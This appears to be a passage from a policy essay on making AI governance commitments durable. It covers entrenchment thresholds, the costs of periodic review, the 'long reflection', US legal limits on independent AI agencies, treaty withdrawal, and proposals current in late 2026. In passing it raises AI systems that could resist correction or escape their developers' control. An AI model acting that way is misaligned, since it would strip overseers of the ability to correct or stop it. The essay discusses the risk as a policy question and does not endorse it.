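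A commitment could start as an ordinary law and become harder to change each time a newly elected legislature renewed it. For example, repeal might require a simple majority for the first ten years, three-fifths after one renewal and two-thirds after three. No country seems to do exactly this. Sweden comes close, because its parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical form, with a general election in between.

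Hardening answers the objection that no opinion about digital minds has yet passed the test of time. How much people learn from each renewal depends on how much more often bad rules fail than good ones. Suppose a rule is thought equally likely to be good or bad, and a good rule has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each review while a bad one has an 80 per cent chance. The chance that the rule is good rises to 63 per cent after three renewals and 85 per cent after ten. But a rule about AI might influence what schools teach and what AI advisers recommend, which could help a bad rule survive. If bad rules survived as often as good ones, the chance that the rule is good would stay at 50 per cent however many legislatures renewed it.

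The remaining design allows a large majority to reopen a commitment at any time. It comes closest to Majone's advice that overriding a body should be neither too easy nor too difficult, but the right threshold is hard to set. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times, although each amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers. An American amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, and Congress last proposed a successful one in 1971. The 13 smallest states, with about 4 per cent of the population, can block any change. In Hungary, by contrast, 53 per cent of the vote gave one party the two-thirds of seats it needed to change the constitution.

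Advanced AI adds two difficulties. First, if a charter gave votes to digital minds, the people who benefited from the charter could create enough of these voters to block any amendment. Second, the systems that enforce the charter must obey a vote to amend it. Rost argues that an override must not require abilities that the body using it lacks. He considers it an open question whether engineers can make a system accept correction when it is capable enough to resist.

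### The cost of revision

Reviews remove some good commitments as well as bad ones, and the losses add up. If a good commitment has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each review, its chance of surviving ten is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰).

Whether this is worth it depends on how many bad commitments the reviews remove and how much harm those would have done. If a bad commitment again has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each review, only about 11 per cent of bad commitments survive all ten. Let *p* be the chance that the commitment is good, *C* the cost of losing a good one and *B* the benefit of removing a bad one. The reviews do more harm than good when:

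0.40*pC* > 0.89(1 − *p*)*B*

If removing a bad commitment matters as much as keeping a good one (*B* = *C*), ten reviews are not worthwhile once people are more than about 69 per cent sure that the commitment is good. If they are 90 per cent sure, ten reviews are worthwhile only if removing a bad commitment matters at least four times as much as keeping a good one.

A ratio of four seems quite plausible for a charter of values. A bad charter could harm people for as long as it lasted, whereas legislators who repealed a good one by mistake could usually adopt it again. Repealing a ban on a weapon that could kill everyone might do far more harm, because even a short lapse could give somebody enough time to build and use it. Reviews of such a ban should probably cover only its wording and enforcement.

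Designers can also lower the required ratio from four to about 2.6 by holding three reviews instead of ten. Requiring a larger majority for repeal helps if it protects good commitments more than bad ones. If it raised the chance of surviving each review to 99 per cent for good commitments and 90 per cent for bad ones, ten reviews would be worthwhile at a ratio of about 1.3.

These figures don't account for when legislators repeal a commitment. One that lasts until the tenth review has already produced much of its benefit or harm, even if they repeal it then.

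### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord would postpone permanent choices much more generally. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It could then begin a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before trying to bring it about. He compares the process to designing a constitution, in which achieving safety would write in the protection of humanity's potential and the reflection would add the direction and limits. People should be confident enough about their broad aims before taking each irreversible step, but they would not have to agree on everything first.

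In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what the best society would be. He doubts that the full version will happen, but he thinks countries can move towards it by keeping their options open, allowing free speech and migration, and letting different cultures and political systems develop side by side.

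The case for waiting is strong if waiting is safe. If civilisation could last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would take only a millionth of that time, so even a slight improvement in the final choice could justify the delay.

But one group could end the reflection for everyone by seizing the resources of space or building an AI system that nobody else could stop. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing this everywhere would require a powerful world government, whose leaders might never want the reflection to end. MacAskill describes a similar difficulty, the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. A body that could stop every irreversible act could probably also stop its own abolition, so the delay might become permanent.

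Countries can sometimes postpone a choice without a powerful enforcer, as they have in Antarctica. Seven countries claim parts of the continent, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze their claims without accepting or rejecting them. A protocol agreed in 1991 bans mining, and from 2048 any of the treaty's voting members can call a conference to review it. The treaty has only a small secretariat, but mining in Antarctica would be very expensive, so nobody has had much reason to break the agreement. A country that expected advanced AI to give it lasting power over its rivals would have a far stronger reason to break a similar agreement.

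A narrower delay would need less enforcement. Governments could, for example, postpone the division of space resources by thirty years and give inspectors only the powers needed to enforce the delay, which would expire when it ended. This would not give humanity centuries to think, but it would be easier to end if the inspectors abused their position.

### Who could create such a body

In the United States, Congress could create an AI commission by ordinary law to serve as a temporary trustee. It could not make the commission permanent, because a later Congress could repeal the law.

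On the reading of *Slaughter* in DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the president could probably dismiss the commissioners at will if they wrote rules, licensed models or fined companies. Long, staggered terms would not protect them much, because a new president could dismiss them all in the first week.

Other safeguards are also in doubt. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether Congress may still limit how many commissioners come from one party. A 2025 executive order makes independent agencies submit major rules to the White House for review, and the president can now dismiss an agency head who refuses.

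MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects the ruling to change fairly little. Presidents could already dismiss the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency at will. He argues that politicians have by custom left decisions about medicines to the drug agency's scientists. An AI agency could test models under the same arrangement. But custom is a weak basis for a promise that must hold under a president who opposes it, and MacCarthy accepts that the present administration might ignore the custom.

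The ruling is more favourable to a body that only makes proposals, because the Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term and can be removed only by Congress. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give this official the job of carrying out the law. A protected AI commission could therefore probably draft a commitment for Congress to ratify, but somebody else would have to enforce it.

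Delegated authority could rest with a court, since the Constitution protects federal judges from dismissal. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. But the judge could act only if the department asked, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. The draft therefore gives companies more protection from a hasty shutdown than it gives the public when a president opposes shutting a model down.

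Giving the task to the Federal Reserve would be legally risky after *Cook*. A constitutional amendment would remove these legal obstacles, but 38 states would have to ratify it.

Countries could create an international body by treaty, but its members could leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained and withdrew almost at once. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

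Forbidding withdrawal would not solve the problem, because a country could stop complying, and only force could then make it obey. Exit is less dangerous if the other members have time to respond. If a country needs two years after leaving to build a forbidden AI system, and the others need six months to stop it or catch up, they can tolerate its exit. If it needs only three months, because it keeps its chips and trained models, they will be too late.

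The Antarctic protocol offers a compromise between exit and permanence. If the members adopt an amendment after a review conference but it has not taken effect within three years, any member may give two years' notice and leave. A frustrated member can therefore leave lawfully, but the others get at least five years' warning. Five years may be enough for mining, but it could be very hard to agree on such a long wait for AI.

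### Current official proposals

No official proposal that was current in early December 2026 would give an unelected body lasting authority over AI.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Status | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies that signed it | In effect, voluntary | Companies stop complying |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Preparing a report | The president dissolves it |
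| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet department | In committee | Congress repeals it |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Introduced | Congress repeals it |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Under way | Either side withdraws |

Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. On 3 December their representatives met administration officials to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by that date to review compliance, though this is only an aim. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal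 enforcement mechanism.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October, has 120 days to report to him on AI's risks. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as a model, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But the force lacks the Fed's independence. Its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorized it.

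Congress may be more active from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member votes. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sounds the most permanent of the bills. It would ban superintelligence for good and pause advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Experts would only advise the department. The ban would still be an ordinary law that a later Congress could repeal. Its scope is also unclear, because the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which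 arguably describes some existing models. The department would have to decide where the ban began, so the bill would not fully meet Tucker's condition that legislators specify the goal.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The same survey mentions an independent AI safety agency that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed. That agency would most resemble the bodies that Majone and Tucker discuss, but the president could probably dismiss its leaders if it enforced rules.

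The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, which include sharing methods for testing models and warning each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one substantive rule, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

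The rule that military AI decisions should involve humans fits Tucker's criteria fairly well, because it is closer to a ban on one weapon than to a charter of values. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent mentions neither a treaty nor inspectors. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, because a military could remove the human from its chain of command by changing its software.
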